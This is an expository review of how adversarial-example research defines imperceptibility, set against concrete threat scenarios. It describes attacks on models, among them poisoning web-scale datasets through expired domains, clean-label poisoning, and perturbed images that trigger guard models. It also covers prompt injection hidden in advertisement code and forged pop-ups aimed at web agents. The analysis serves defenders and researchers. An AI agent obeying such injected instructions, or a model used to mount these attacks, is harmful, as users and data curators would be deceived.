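# Imperceptibility and label preservation as separate constraints on adversarial examples

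## Adversarial examples and three questions a person can answer about them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The usual illustration is a photograph with a little noise added, which looks the same to people but which an image-recognition model labels differently. Researchers have made adversarial examples from pictures, speech, spam e-mail and malicious software. They study them partly because an attacker could use one to get past an automated check, and partly because the errors show how differently models and people can recognise things.

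Most work on adversarial examples also requires the altered input to resemble the original to a person, because otherwise it would not be surprising that a model treats the two differently. Some papers require that nobody can tell the altered input from the original, some that it raises no suspicion, and some only that it still shows the same thing. The most common term, "imperceptible", covers the first two requirements without separating them, and many papers take the third for granted.

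### Classifiers, budgets and true labels

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. When the input is a picture, the classifier receives it as numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The clean input, or original, is the photograph before an attacker changes it. The perturbation is what the attacker adds to its numbers.

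Attackers usually compute the perturbation from the model itself. The simplest method works out whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the model's error, then moves every number by the same small amount in that direction. Stronger methods take many smaller steps, and after each one they pull back any number that has moved too far from its starting value.

"Too far" needs a measure, and the measure is a norm. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, describe the three in common use. L0 counts how many pixels changed. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two rows of numbers. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number:

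‖x′ − x‖∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original, and ε is the attacker's budget. A common budget for photographs is 8/255 under L∞, which means that no colour value can change by more than 8 steps out of 255. A pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) can take any values from (192, 112, 32) to (208, 128, 48). Every pixel can change this much at once, so the ball contains an enormous number of pictures, all close to the original by this one measure.

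The true label of an input is the label people would give it, regardless of the model's prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, represent it as an oracle 𝒪, a function that returns the right class for any input, or a special mark for an input that fits no class. Since nobody has such a function, in their experiments they asked several people and accepted a label when at least about 70% of them agreed on it.

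### The three questions

People who see an altered image beside its original can be asked whether the two are the same. If they cannot tell, the altered image is indistinguishable from the original. People who see only the altered image can be asked whether someone has altered it. If they do not suspect anything, the image is inconspicuous. People can also be asked what the altered image shows. If they give the answer they would have given for the original, the alteration is label-preserving, even if they can clearly see that the image has been altered.

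The first two questions differ in the reference, meaning whatever the observer can compare the image with. The reference may be the exact original, other clean images of the same kind, or nothing.

Indistinguishability is the most demanding of the three criteria. People who cannot tell two images apart have no grounds for labelling them differently or for suspecting one more than the other, though they may suspect both, since some unmodified images look odd. The reverse does not hold, because an image can keep its label or avoid suspicion and still look different from the original. An image can also meet either of these two criteria without meeting the other, as the next four examples show.

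The first is faint noise within the 8/255 budget. The second is a photo filter that shifts the colours of the whole image. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of change on computer science students, using 20 published attacks and collecting more than 30,000 answers. One group saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged single images as benign or suspicious. A third judged single images without a reference. The filter was Instagram's "Nashville", used as a backdoor trigger. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with a model's training so that it gives a chosen label to any image with the trigger. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) also tested noise. They showed online workers an original and its altered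 version one after the other, for a second each, and asked whether they were the same.

The third example is a printed patch from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), in which Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a pattern that pushes a classifier towards one label wherever it appears in the picture. They printed the pattern as a sticker and laid it on a table near a banana, and the classifier classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The fourth comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of digits.

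| Example | Are these two images the same? | Has someone altered this image? | What does it show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise (at most 8 steps out of 255) | People disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues: 39% of answers "different". Liu and colleagues: 62%, averaged over noise attacks | People disagree. Liu and colleagues: 49% of answers "suspicious", with other clean images to compare | The same thing as the original |
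| Photo filter over the whole image | No. Liu and colleagues: 98.6% "different" | Mostly not noticed. Liu and colleagues: 33% to 39% "suspicious" | The same thing as the original |
| Printed patch beside the object | No, the sticker is in plain view | Depends on the scene; no count for the printed sticker | A banana, and a sticker |
| Handwritten 3 changed in 20 pixels | No | Probably not noticed; no count | A 5, where the original showed a 3 |

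No two rows of the table match. The percentages need careful interpretation, and a few of the cells rest on judgement. The researchers didn't ask people to name the object in either noise experiment, so the entries in the last column for noise and for the filter are what anyone looking at such pictures would expect.

The two noise figures in the first column differ because the experiments differed. Laidlaw and colleagues used photographs and gave people one second per image. Liu and colleagues let people look at both images side by side for as long as they liked, and enlarged the images that were only 32 pixels across. Their average also includes attacks with no fixed budget. For one of these, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, only 23.3% of answers were "different". They also found that noise is harder to see in a busy photograph than on a digit with a plain background.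 How often people notice noise of "8 out of 255" therefore depends on the picture and on how long they look.

People also call untouched images altered. When Laidlaw and colleagues showed the same image twice, 4.1% of answers were "different". In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the corresponding error rate was 5.2% for side-by-side pairs, 12.5% for single images with clean ones to compare, and 23.7% for single images with no reference. The filter's suspicion rate, in the thirties, is therefore higher than the rate for clean images but much closer to it than to 98.6%. Most people who saw the filtered photograph on its own did not suspect it, but nearly everyone who saw it next to its original noticed a change. The filtered photograph is therefore the clearest example of an image that fails the first question and does fairly well on the second.

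The printed patch is harder to categorize. Liu and colleagues found that people spotted patches about nine times in ten on average, but those were small squares, watermarks and similar marks pasted into digital images. A sticker on a real table is part of the scene, so the photograph is unaltered, and an observer might find the table odd rather than the image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls the printed patch visible but "arguably inconspicuous". That is a reasonable opinion given how common stickers are, but whether it is right would depend on where the sticker is and who is looking.

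A person who sees only the altered digit sees a slightly untidy 5 and has little reason to suspect a change. A model trained to keep its answer steady under small changes still returns 3, as it did for the original, and is wrong because it did not change its answer. L0 distance counts the changed pixels, and the altered image is within an L0 distance that papers commonly report as their budget. A norm ball can therefore contain images whose true label is different from the original's.

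### How a finding became a definition

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a neural network classified correctly, picked some other label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value staying in its permitted range.

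Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search that weighs the size of r against the model's error on the label l. The search worked on every network and image they tried. In their best-known figure, photographs of different objects appear beside altered copies that look the same in print. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the copies "ostrich".

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calls the change both "hardly perceptible" and "imperceptible", and supports these descriptions with pictures and a measure of average distortion. Over 64 examples, the distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 steps out of 255 in pixel value. Making networks misclassify handwritten digits took far more distortion, between 0.058 and 0.14, or roughly 15 to 36 steps.

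Later research relied heavily on the paper's remark that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change the class of an image. The argument goes from the first question to the third. If the images look the same, they show the same thing, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. This argument is sound for the ostrich pictures, and it meant that nobody had to ask people for a new label.

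The descriptions hardened after that. *Intriguing properties* had "hardly perceptible"; a year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summed up the result as differences "indistinguishable to the human eye". Serban and colleagues, in their survey, give the minimal-perturbation problem as the formal definition of an adversarial example and trace it to the 2013 paper. Others fixed a budget in place of searching for the minimum. In the customary form, which Tramèr and colleagues set out in order to criticise it, an adversarial example is an input x* that meets two conditions:

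f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Human judgment enters this formula only through the choice of ε, which assumes that every input in the ball keeps its true label. The usual ε has grown since the 2013 ostrich examples. A one-step attack at 8/255 moves nearly every colour value by the full 8 steps, several times the average distortion in 2013. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that the perturbations in then-recent work were usually large enough to see. Yet *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial examples as slightly perturbed natural inputs that seem identical to the originals to the human eye.

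Attacks on classifiers have never had to be limited to small changes. Serban and colleagues point out that research on fooling spam filters goes back to 2004, and that early attacks could rewrite every character of an e-mail. They question the insistence on small changes where the machine cannot distinguish a small change from a large one. They conclude that small changes matter for robustness, meaning whether a model stays stable when its inputs change slightly, but that their importance for security is often overstated.

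### The broader definition

In 2017 Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, and colleagues published another definition on OpenAI's blog, which describes adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopt this definition and sort attackers by what they may do to an input, from those limited to changes nobody can detect to those with no restrictions.

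Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a lecture, explains his definition of "adversarial example". He says that he coined the term, that the field has no agreed definition, and that usage has changed since the first paper. Under his definition, an adversarial example need not be made from a clean input. He deliberately photographed an apple in an odd setting, a mesh bag, and a good vision model returned the single tag "material". He counts that picture as an adversarial example. The attacker need not succeed either, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. His third point, which differs most from common usage, is that a mistake is a departure from the correct answer, and people can be mistaken too. Human labels may be the best approximation to the truth for recognising objects in pictures, so they are a very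 good substitute for the true labels, but still only a substitute.

All four examples fit the broader definition. Under the narrow one, with ε at 8/255 in L∞, only the noise qualifies, because the filter, the patch and the digit each change some colour values by much more than ε. Even under an L0 budget that allowed the digit, it would fail the other condition, because the model's answer never changed.

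Under the broader definition, someone has to label an input before we can know whether a model has erred on it, and asking people about each attack image is slow and expensive. The norm ball avoids this by giving each input the label of the nearest clean input. Goodfellow sees this as the norm ball's whole purpose. He says researchers should make ε as large as they can without changing the class, and he calls it a common misconception that perturbations should be small enough to be imperceptible. He also describes the norm-ball setting as a toy game, useful for basic research but far from any practical attack.

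So researchers can use the same formula with different goals. Those who want indistinguishable images have a reason to keep ε too small for people to see the change, while those who want label-preserving images have a reason to raise it until the labels begin to change. A budget of 8/255 is hard to justify for indistinguishability, since many people noticed the noise, but it is cautious for label preservation, at least on photographs.

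### Two nested sets

Laidlaw and colleagues draw the line between these aims explicitly. They begin from the threat model, which is the set of changes that a defender assumes an attacker can make. Their perceptual threat model contains every perturbation of a natural image that a person cannot perceive. To state it formally they suppose a true perceptual distance d* between images, and a threshold ε* below which nobody can tell two images apart:

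d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*

Nobody can compute d*, so they train and test models with a distance taken from the inner layers of a neural network instead. The other set, the unrestricted threat model, comes from earlier work and contains any input that people and the classifier label differently, without reference to an original input.

The perceptual set lies inside the unrestricted set, because people who cannot see a change keep their label, and a model that switches labels no longer matches them. The patch shows that the unrestricted set is larger. People can see the sticker and still label the image "banana", but the model labels it "toaster", so the patch is in the unrestricted set but not the perceptual one. The same is true of the altered digit if the model still labels it 3.

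Laidlaw and colleagues' diagram of the two sets places attacks with an L∞ budget almost entirely inside the perceptual set. Their experiment supports this for small budgets. At 2 steps out of 255, 7% of answers were "different", and at 4 steps 11% were, not far above the 4.1% for identical pairs. At 8 steps the figure was 39%, so people often noticed a change that the diagram treats as nearly invisible.

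Whether an image belongs to the larger, unrestricted set depends on the classifier as well as the image. A photograph with a patch that fools one model but not another is in the set only for the first model, although people would answer all three questions about it the same way in both cases. Neither set depends on whether an image looks suspicious. The filtered photograph, which most people accept when they see it alone, and an obviously doctored picture are both outside the perceptual set, and both are in the unrestricted set if the model misclassifies them.

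## Working out which constraint an attack scenario imposes

A defender can learn which changes to prepare for by describing one attack concretely, including what the attacker wants and who is present, and then answering five questions.

1. Who sees the altered input, if anyone?
2. What can that person compare it with: the exact original, other clean inputs, or nothing?
3. Does that person side with the attacker, oppose the attacker, or not care?
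4. What must the input still show or do for the attack to be worth making?
5. Can the attacker choose the starting point, or does the attack have to begin from a particular input?

If nobody sees an input, the only constraints on it come from the job it has to do. If an opponent sees it without the original, it has to be inconspicuous. Indistinguishability can matter only when an opponent has the original and compares the two, since a collaborator who spots the change will keep quiet about it. Gilmer and colleagues add that, besides viewing time, it matters whether people have a reason to look for differences. A guard looking for a forgery will catch changes that a casual viewer misses.

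The starting point matters because an attacker who can choose it may not need to alter it. Every classifier in practical use gets some ordinary inputs wrong, so the attacker can send unaltered pictures until one works. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. An attacker who has to get one particular picture past the model has to change it if the model recognises it.

### Five kinds of attacker

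Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups by the inputs that each may submit.

| Constraint | Starting point | What the submitted input must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Assigned | People cannot detect any change from the starting point |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Assigned | Any change, however visible, as long as the content survives: a picture of a particular person must clearly still show that person |
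| Non-suspicious input | Chosen | People take it for a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Chosen | It contains a required kind of content (any cat, not one particular cat) or does a required job, as a malicious program must |
| Unconstrained input | Chosen | Nothing |

"Non-suspicious" means the same as "inconspicuous" in earlier paragraphs, and "payload-preserving" describes a program that must still run. Content preservation is close to label preservation, but they differ when labels are coarse. If the label is only "cat", an attacker can replace one cat with another, which changes the content but keeps the label.

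Real attackers often face more than one of these limits. Poisoned training data, for example, may have to look ordinary and match its label. So it's safer to answer the five questions and write down every limit that follows than to pick a single row.

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, propose a different classification, with self-driving cars in mind. They assume that a perturbation should be imperceptible or inconspicuous, and they distinguish four ways to achieve this. The perturbation can be small by a norm, unremarkable by some other measure of similarity, hidden from detection software, or hidden in the model's output. The last category is useful because a person may be watching the model's output rather than its input. If a car's display suddenly showed an impossible traffic scene, the driver would know that something was wrong without looking at the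 camera image. But because they start from imperceptibility, their classification leaves out attacks that nobody is watching, including several common ones.

### From the boxing match to the stop sign

In one scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match, and an automated system tries to recognise the copyrighted broadcast and shut the stream down. The viewers side with the pirate and will put up with cropping, an added border or a recording filmed off a television, as long as they can enjoy the fight. The pirate has to show this particular match, so the constraint is content-preserving. The opponent has the original, and the detector works by matching streams against it. The pirate therefore has a reason to move away from the original, because an indistinguishable copy would be the easiest to catch.

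Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a particular person needs the pictures to clearly show that person. The people who see them are neutral third parties, not collaborators. A troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network has more freedom, because many different pictures would do.

In the banned-face scenario, the attack must be inconspicuous. Cameras at a guarded site check faces against a list, and a group of people on the list needs to get any one of its members in. Without guards, the attack would be unconstrained, but the guards make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. They don't know all the faces on the list and have no original to compare against, only a general idea of how faces look. The intruders can therefore wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face, whether or not it resembles the wearer.

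Some attackers do better if the true label changes. Suppose an intruder has to pass as a specific person who has permission to enter. Special glasses might fool the face-recognition system, but a guard who compares the match on the screen with the person at the door would still see the wrong face. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools both. They make a similar point about a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch, so the attacker may prefer ordinary forgery.

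Spam has to deliver its advertisement. The sender writes the message from scratch, and it can work even if it looks strange to the recipient. Malware has to run and do its damage, and normally nobody reads its code first. Attackers can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working, so a limit on the number of altered features has little relevance. Both attacks are payload-preserving, and neither needs an original input to modify.

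A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can do it with no one watching. The thief must still build something that works in front of the camera, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately from what a person would notice.

Suppose an attacker embeds a command for a voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that a device in the home unlocks a door or makes a purchase. The sound has to be inconspicuous only if somebody is in the room and the device carries out the command without answering aloud. If the device confirms the order by voice, the person finds out anyway, so disguising the command gains the attacker little.

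Papers often use attacks on stop signs to justify research on small perturbations, but opinions differ on what constraint, if any, this scenario imposes. Gilmer and colleagues say that someone who wants self-driving cars to crash can make essentially any change to the sign or its surroundings, and could put a bag over it or knock it down. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog essay about their paper, classes the same attack as non-suspicious and suggests dangling a fake branch in front of the sign. The two readings assume different goals. An attacker who needs one crash today can ignore passers-by, but one who wants the sign to keep failing for weeks needs a change that drivers and road crews won't report. They would compare the sign with other stop signs, since nobody is likely to have a picture of this one from the day before.

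The essay also puts the altered licence plate among the non-suspicious attacks. Gilmer and colleagues see some reason to keep this plate close to the original, in case the police stop the car for something else. An officer can read the number and check it, so the plate should still show the right one. However, the officer has no earlier photograph to compare it with. A little mud or a glare-producing spray would also defeat the camera more simply. A reading error might not help the driver, because people can review the photographs and a wrongly ticketed driver can contest the fine.

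### The missing case for indistinguishability

Gilmer and colleagues report that they found no compelling example, among real products, services and systems, of an attack that required an indistinguishable change. They concede that many attackers would benefit from a less visible change, which is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. They count these as advantages rather than requirements, since an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input.

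A model that withstands all indistinguishable changes has dealt with the threat if the attacker needs the change to be indistinguishable. An attacker who only prefers such a change can use a noticeable one instead, and the model may still fail against it.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found that researchers historically studied the indistinguishable and content-preserving settings and had recently moved into the non-suspicious and content-constrained ones. They think the 2018 complaint that this research has little to do with real security problems still partly holds.

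They also offer a formal definition of indistinguishability, and it shows how easily the reference drops out. They borrow the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography. A distinguisher D takes an input and returns 1 if it judges the input adversarial and 0 if it judges it benign. The adversarial inputs are indistinguishable if D returns 1 equally often for both kinds:

|Pr[D(x) = 1 for adversarial x] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for benign x]| = 0

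D receives one input at a time, so it cannot compare an altered image with its original. The formula therefore defines what this report calls inconspicuousness. An altered photograph could satisfy it perfectly even if anyone with the original could see the change at once.

### Training data and the people who check it

An exception is most likely in data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model learns a mistake. Someone may inspect the data before training and might have a clean copy of it.

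Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could insert bad examples into very large image datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images at its addresses, so later users no longer get the images the curator saw. In 2023, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used dataset, would have cost $60, and that share is enough for some published attacks.

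The curator saw the original picture, but the published list contains no copy of it, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. The person who downloads the data has only the new picture and the old caption. Carlini and colleagues propose also giving that person a cryptographic hash of the original, a short code computed from the file that changes if anything in the file does. Six of the ten collections they examined adopted such checks after they reported the problem. A picture with one altered pixel fails this check just as a completely different picture does. The attacker therefore gains nothing by making the new picture indistinguishable from the original to people, whether the downloader checks the hash or checks nothing.

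Hashes reject even harmless changes, such as resizing a picture or saving it in another format, so a curator with a source copy might prefer to compare the two versions by eye. A poisoned picture would then have to be indistinguishable from its source, which makes imperceptibility a real constraint. This scenario is narrow, though, because nobody can check billions of pictures by eye.

An opponent who holds the original may still notice the change too late. Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, on Wikipedia, where editors undo vandalism within minutes on average. A program makes public copies of the whole encyclopedia by reading the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach an article and edit the text just before. Editors can then restore the earlier version, but the altered text stays in the copy.

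Other poisoning attacks have to get past a person who checks labels. An attacker who relabels pictures of dogs as cats risks being caught by anyone who looks through the data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the pictures but leaves the labels correct. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as the stealthier method because each example still agrees with its label. One technique, feature collision, alters a picture until the model's internal representation of it almost matches that of a different, target picture. A model trained on the altered picture may then misclassify the target. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces clean-label attacks to work from 2018 and explains that the attacker is restricted to correct labels because they have no control over how examples are labeled.

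The inspector opposes the attacker, sees a picture with its label, and can compare it with other pictures of the same class. The picture must therefore keep its true label and should not look tampered with. The inspector has the original only if the attacker took it from a source the inspector can look up, and the attacker can avoid this by starting from a private photograph.

Many training collections get no human inspection. Carlini and colleagues note that early poisoning attacks targeted curated data and that attackers tried to hide their changes from human annotators, which isn't necessary with uncurated data. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) considers training images that software selects from anonymous, unvetted sources, where full human oversight is impractical. An attacker in that setting has to get past the selection software but doesn't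 have to make the changes imperceptible to people.

### Owners who alter their own pictures

An artist can use the same technique defensively. The tool in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) adds small changes to an artwork before the artist posts it online. If someone, whom the paper calls a mimic, then trains an image generator on the posted pictures to copy the artist's style, the generator learns a different style.

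Unlike almost everyone in the attack scenarios, the artist has the exact original and cares about any difference from it. Customers and followers see only the posted version. The mimic opposes the alteration and also lacks the original, but may have the artist's older, unprotected works to compare it with. In one test, Shan and colleagues assumed that an artist had protected only a quarter of their online works.

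The evidence suggests that artists require less than indistinguishability, though they could reasonably demand it. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 members of the artist community, and 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. An artist can see a change and still accept it, so this result doesn't show that the altered works were indistinguishable from the originals. Keeping the picture recognisable would not be enough, since a badly smeared painting might still be recognisable. The requirement lies between the indistinguishable and content-preserving rows of the table above, and the artist sets it.

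The changes should also avoid alerting the mimic. *StyleProtect* (2025), which proposes a similar tool, warns that conspicuous changes may alert a person who wants to copy the work, as well as undermine its authenticity. Its experiments compare each protected picture with the clean one. That comparison is suited to the artist's concern about authenticity, but testing whether a picture would make the mimic suspicious requires judging it without the original.

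*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) found that the same L∞ budget produces a more visible change on artworks with simple texture. To test whether this explained why protection worked better for some artworks than for others, the researchers matched visibility using LPIPS, which measures the difference between images using the inner layers of a neural network. Matching reduced the spread in protection between artworks by only 10% to 19%. An artist who accepts a more visible change can't assume correspondingly better protection.

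### Harmless pictures that set off a safety filter

Services that let people submit pictures to an AI system often put a second model, called a guard model, in front of it to reject requests that break the rules. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the guard to reject harmless requests, so that users lose trust in the service. The attacker alters photographs of everyday scenes and spreads them on social media or image-sharing sites. When people download these photographs and use them in ordinary requests, the guard rejects the requests.

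The threat model requires the changes to be imperceptible, so that users don't notice any tampering and keep sharing the pictures. This justifies making the pictures inconspicuous, but the changes themselves could be visible, because the people who download the pictures are strangers with no stake in the attack who normally can't see the originals. The attacker can even start from a private photograph that has no public original. A colour filter would raise no more suspicion than faint noise, and perhaps less. The picture must also remain harmless, because otherwise the guard would be right to reject it.

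Shi and colleagues enforce the requirement with a norm ball, at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. On one of their two sets of test pictures, their attack on one widely used guard succeeded for 78.4% of realistic requests at the smaller budget and 82.8% at the larger, so the stricter limit reduced success only slightly. They call the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, and support this with example pictures and average LPIPS distances of 0.21 and 0.31, which they describe as low. They report no test on people. Since many people in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment noticed noise at 8/255, the claim is doubtful at 16/255. This may not matter for the attack, because the users it targets never see both versions of a picture.

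### Assistants that read web pages

Software agents now carry out tasks on websites for users, working from the page's code, a screenshot or both. An attacker who controls part of a page can try to divert an agent from the user's task. Threat models from 2025 and 2026 mostly limit which parts of the page or system the attacker can reach, and only some of their limits concern what a person would notice.

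*DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, includes an attacker who buys advertising space and hides instructions in parts of the advertisement's code that agents read but the page does not display. A person watching the screen sees only the advertisement, so the hidden text can say anything without that person noticing, but the visible part has to pass as an advertisement. In a simulated discussion forum, pop-up windows that carried hidden instructions succeeded at rates from 88.5% to 97.4%.

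Other attacks put the deception in plain view. In *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), the attacker can add forged system alerts, administrative notices, document stamps or video overlays to what the agent sees, but cannot change the user's instruction or the agent's tools and permissions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses 360 attack pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session has expired. The screenshot doesn't show the attacker's web address behind the button. The pop-up can be as large and bright as the attacker likes, provided it resembles pop-ups people already know.

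A person looking at the same screen might well make the same mistake. *SusBench* (2025) tested people and agents on manipulative web designs and found 19 cases where at least one of them failed to avoid a pop-up advertisement. In 16 of these, those who failed included people, agents that saw only an image of the page, or both. Many of the pop-ups were hard to dismiss, and in one the designer had deliberately made the close button hard to see. In such cases a defender can't rely on a watching user to catch the agent's mistakes.

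The attack in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) is closer to the older work on images. The attacker controls one image among competing listings, such as a product thumbnail, and the attack has to work wherever the page places it. Shoppers may also see the thumbnail alongside the other listings, so it has to look like a normal product picture. They probably can't compare it with the original, since only the seller is likely to have that.

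The same holds for most content that an attacker adds to a page. The site's operator may have an earlier version of the page, but an advertisement or a new listing is supposed to be new, so there is nothing to compare it with. Often nobody is looking, since people use these agents to avoid doing the task themselves. *AgentHijack* (2026) lists faint text along with pop-ups and advertisements in its summary of earlier attacks. If a user is watching, it makes sense for the text to be faint, and a pop-up has to look legitimate. Neither precaution is necessary if nobody is watching.

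### Scenarios and their constraints

The table gives the answers for each scenario. Where a constraint depends on a condition, the condition is part of the entry.

| Scenario | Who sees the input | Reference | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated boxing match | Viewers, on the attacker's side | None; the detector has the original broadcast | Content-preserving |
| Banned face passing guards | Guards, opposed | Other faces | Inconspicuous |
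| Spam | Recipients | Other e-mails | Payload-preserving |
| Malware | Normally nobody | None | Payload-preserving |
| Stolen phone | Nobody | None | Unconstrained, apart from physical limits |
| Stop sign | Drivers and road crews | Other stop signs | Unconstrained for a single crash; inconspicuous if the attack must last |
| Licence plate | Police and people who review photographs | The registered number and other plates | Inconspicuous, with the number still readable to an officer |
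| Replaced pictures in a web-scale collection | Usually nobody | A hash, if the curator published one | None from human perception; no altered file passes a hash check |
| Training data that a curator compares by eye | Curator, opposed | The exact original | Indistinguishable |
| Clean-label poisoning | Inspector, opposed | The label and other pictures of the class | Label-preserving and inconspicuous |
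| Artwork altered by its owner | The artist; customers; the mimic, opposed | The original for the artist; at most other works for the rest | Acceptable to the artist; inconspicuous to the mimic |
| Harmless pictures that set off a safety filter | Strangers who download them | Other pictures | Inconspicuous and still harmless |
| Instructions hidden in an advertisement's code | Nobody sees the instructions; the user may see the advertisement | Other advertisements | None on the hidden text; the visible part inconspicuous |
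| Forged pop-up or alert | The user, if watching | Other pop-ups | Inconspicuous if the user is watching; otherwise unconstrained |
| Altered product picture | Shoppers, and the user if watching | Other listings | Inconspicuous, and still showing the product |

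## What recorded attacks and their human targets show

The five questions lead to predictions about how attackers behave outside the laboratory. A phishing page, for example, imitates a company's website to collect passwords or card numbers from its visitors, who normally see it without the genuine page beside it. It has to look like one of the company's pages, and its form has to work, but it doesn't have to match any particular page closely. Readers of an advertisement for something that a platform forbids may want what it offers, so the advertisement can look strange as long as they can read it. Researchers have collected real examples of both, and have shown phishing pages to people.

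### Phishing pages that a detector could not settle

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether attackers use the methods that researchers study. The usual attacks compute gradients from a model to decide how to change each number in an input. The team obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand.

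Later papers count all 9,000 as evasions. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system of this kind works. It compares a page with the genuine pages of well-known brands and computes its confidence that the page imitates one of them. It blocks the page if confidence is high, treats it as harmless if confidence is low, and otherwise queues it for a human analyst. Pages in the queue evaded the automatic block, so users could open them, but the detector had not classified them as harmless.

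The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Someone could have built such a page without knowing anything about the detector.

Two researchers then examined 100 pages that seemed to contain deliberate tricks and recorded the ones they saw. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints their counts. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 showed signs of cropping. Sixteen had no company name and 13 had no logo. Others had a stretched logo, a different logo or a patterned background. The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick.

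A person can see all these changes. They distort or remove the features that the detector compares, mainly the name and logo, but the page still prompts for a password. Removing the logo also makes the page less like the one it imitates, so the attacker accepts some risk of making visitors suspicious in order to evade the detector.

Nobody asked the attackers what they intended, so a blurry logo may only be a careless copy. The paper's title is also about method, not visibility. An attacker can compute gradients to design a conspicuous sticker, or hide something from people without computing anything. Method and visibility are still connected, because a tiny perturbation usually has to be designed for a particular model, which requires gradients or a great many trial submissions, while blurring a logo requires neither.

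### What visitors noticed

Draganovic and colleagues chose 18 phishing pages that had gone through such a queue and mixed in two genuine ones. They advertised the questionnaire on social media as a survey about website content and did not mention phishing. Each of the 126 participants saw the 20 screenshots one at a time and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it showed a webpage of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5.

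Everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the most convincing fakes first, so that a crude one would not put people on their guard early. Ratings fell towards the end. The researchers had marked the eighteenth screenshot, a Netflix page that looked nothing like the real sign-up page, as very easy to spot. Men still gave it about 2.8 and women about 3.3, close to the middle of the scale.

These ratings are a loose guide to how many visitors would have typed in a password, since someone could agree with the statement and still doubt the page. The researchers also picked the 18 pages by hand, and they say most of the pages the company gave them were poorly made. With only two genuine pages in the set, it's hard to say how much higher a genuine page would normally score.

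Yuan, Hao and colleagues took the opposite approach and told their 470 participants, all in the United States, that the study was about phishing. Knowing this gives people a better chance of spotting a phishing page than they would have in ordinary browsing. Each person saw screenshots from 15 different brands, seven genuine and eight phishing, without the web addresses. Nobody saw both a phishing page and the genuine page it imitated, or both the altered and unaltered versions of a phishing page.

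Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four pages that the researchers had altered until their own detector missed them, and four of the real pages from the collection of 100. People rated each page on a scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate" and explained their rating. The researchers coded the explanations that mentioned something about the page.

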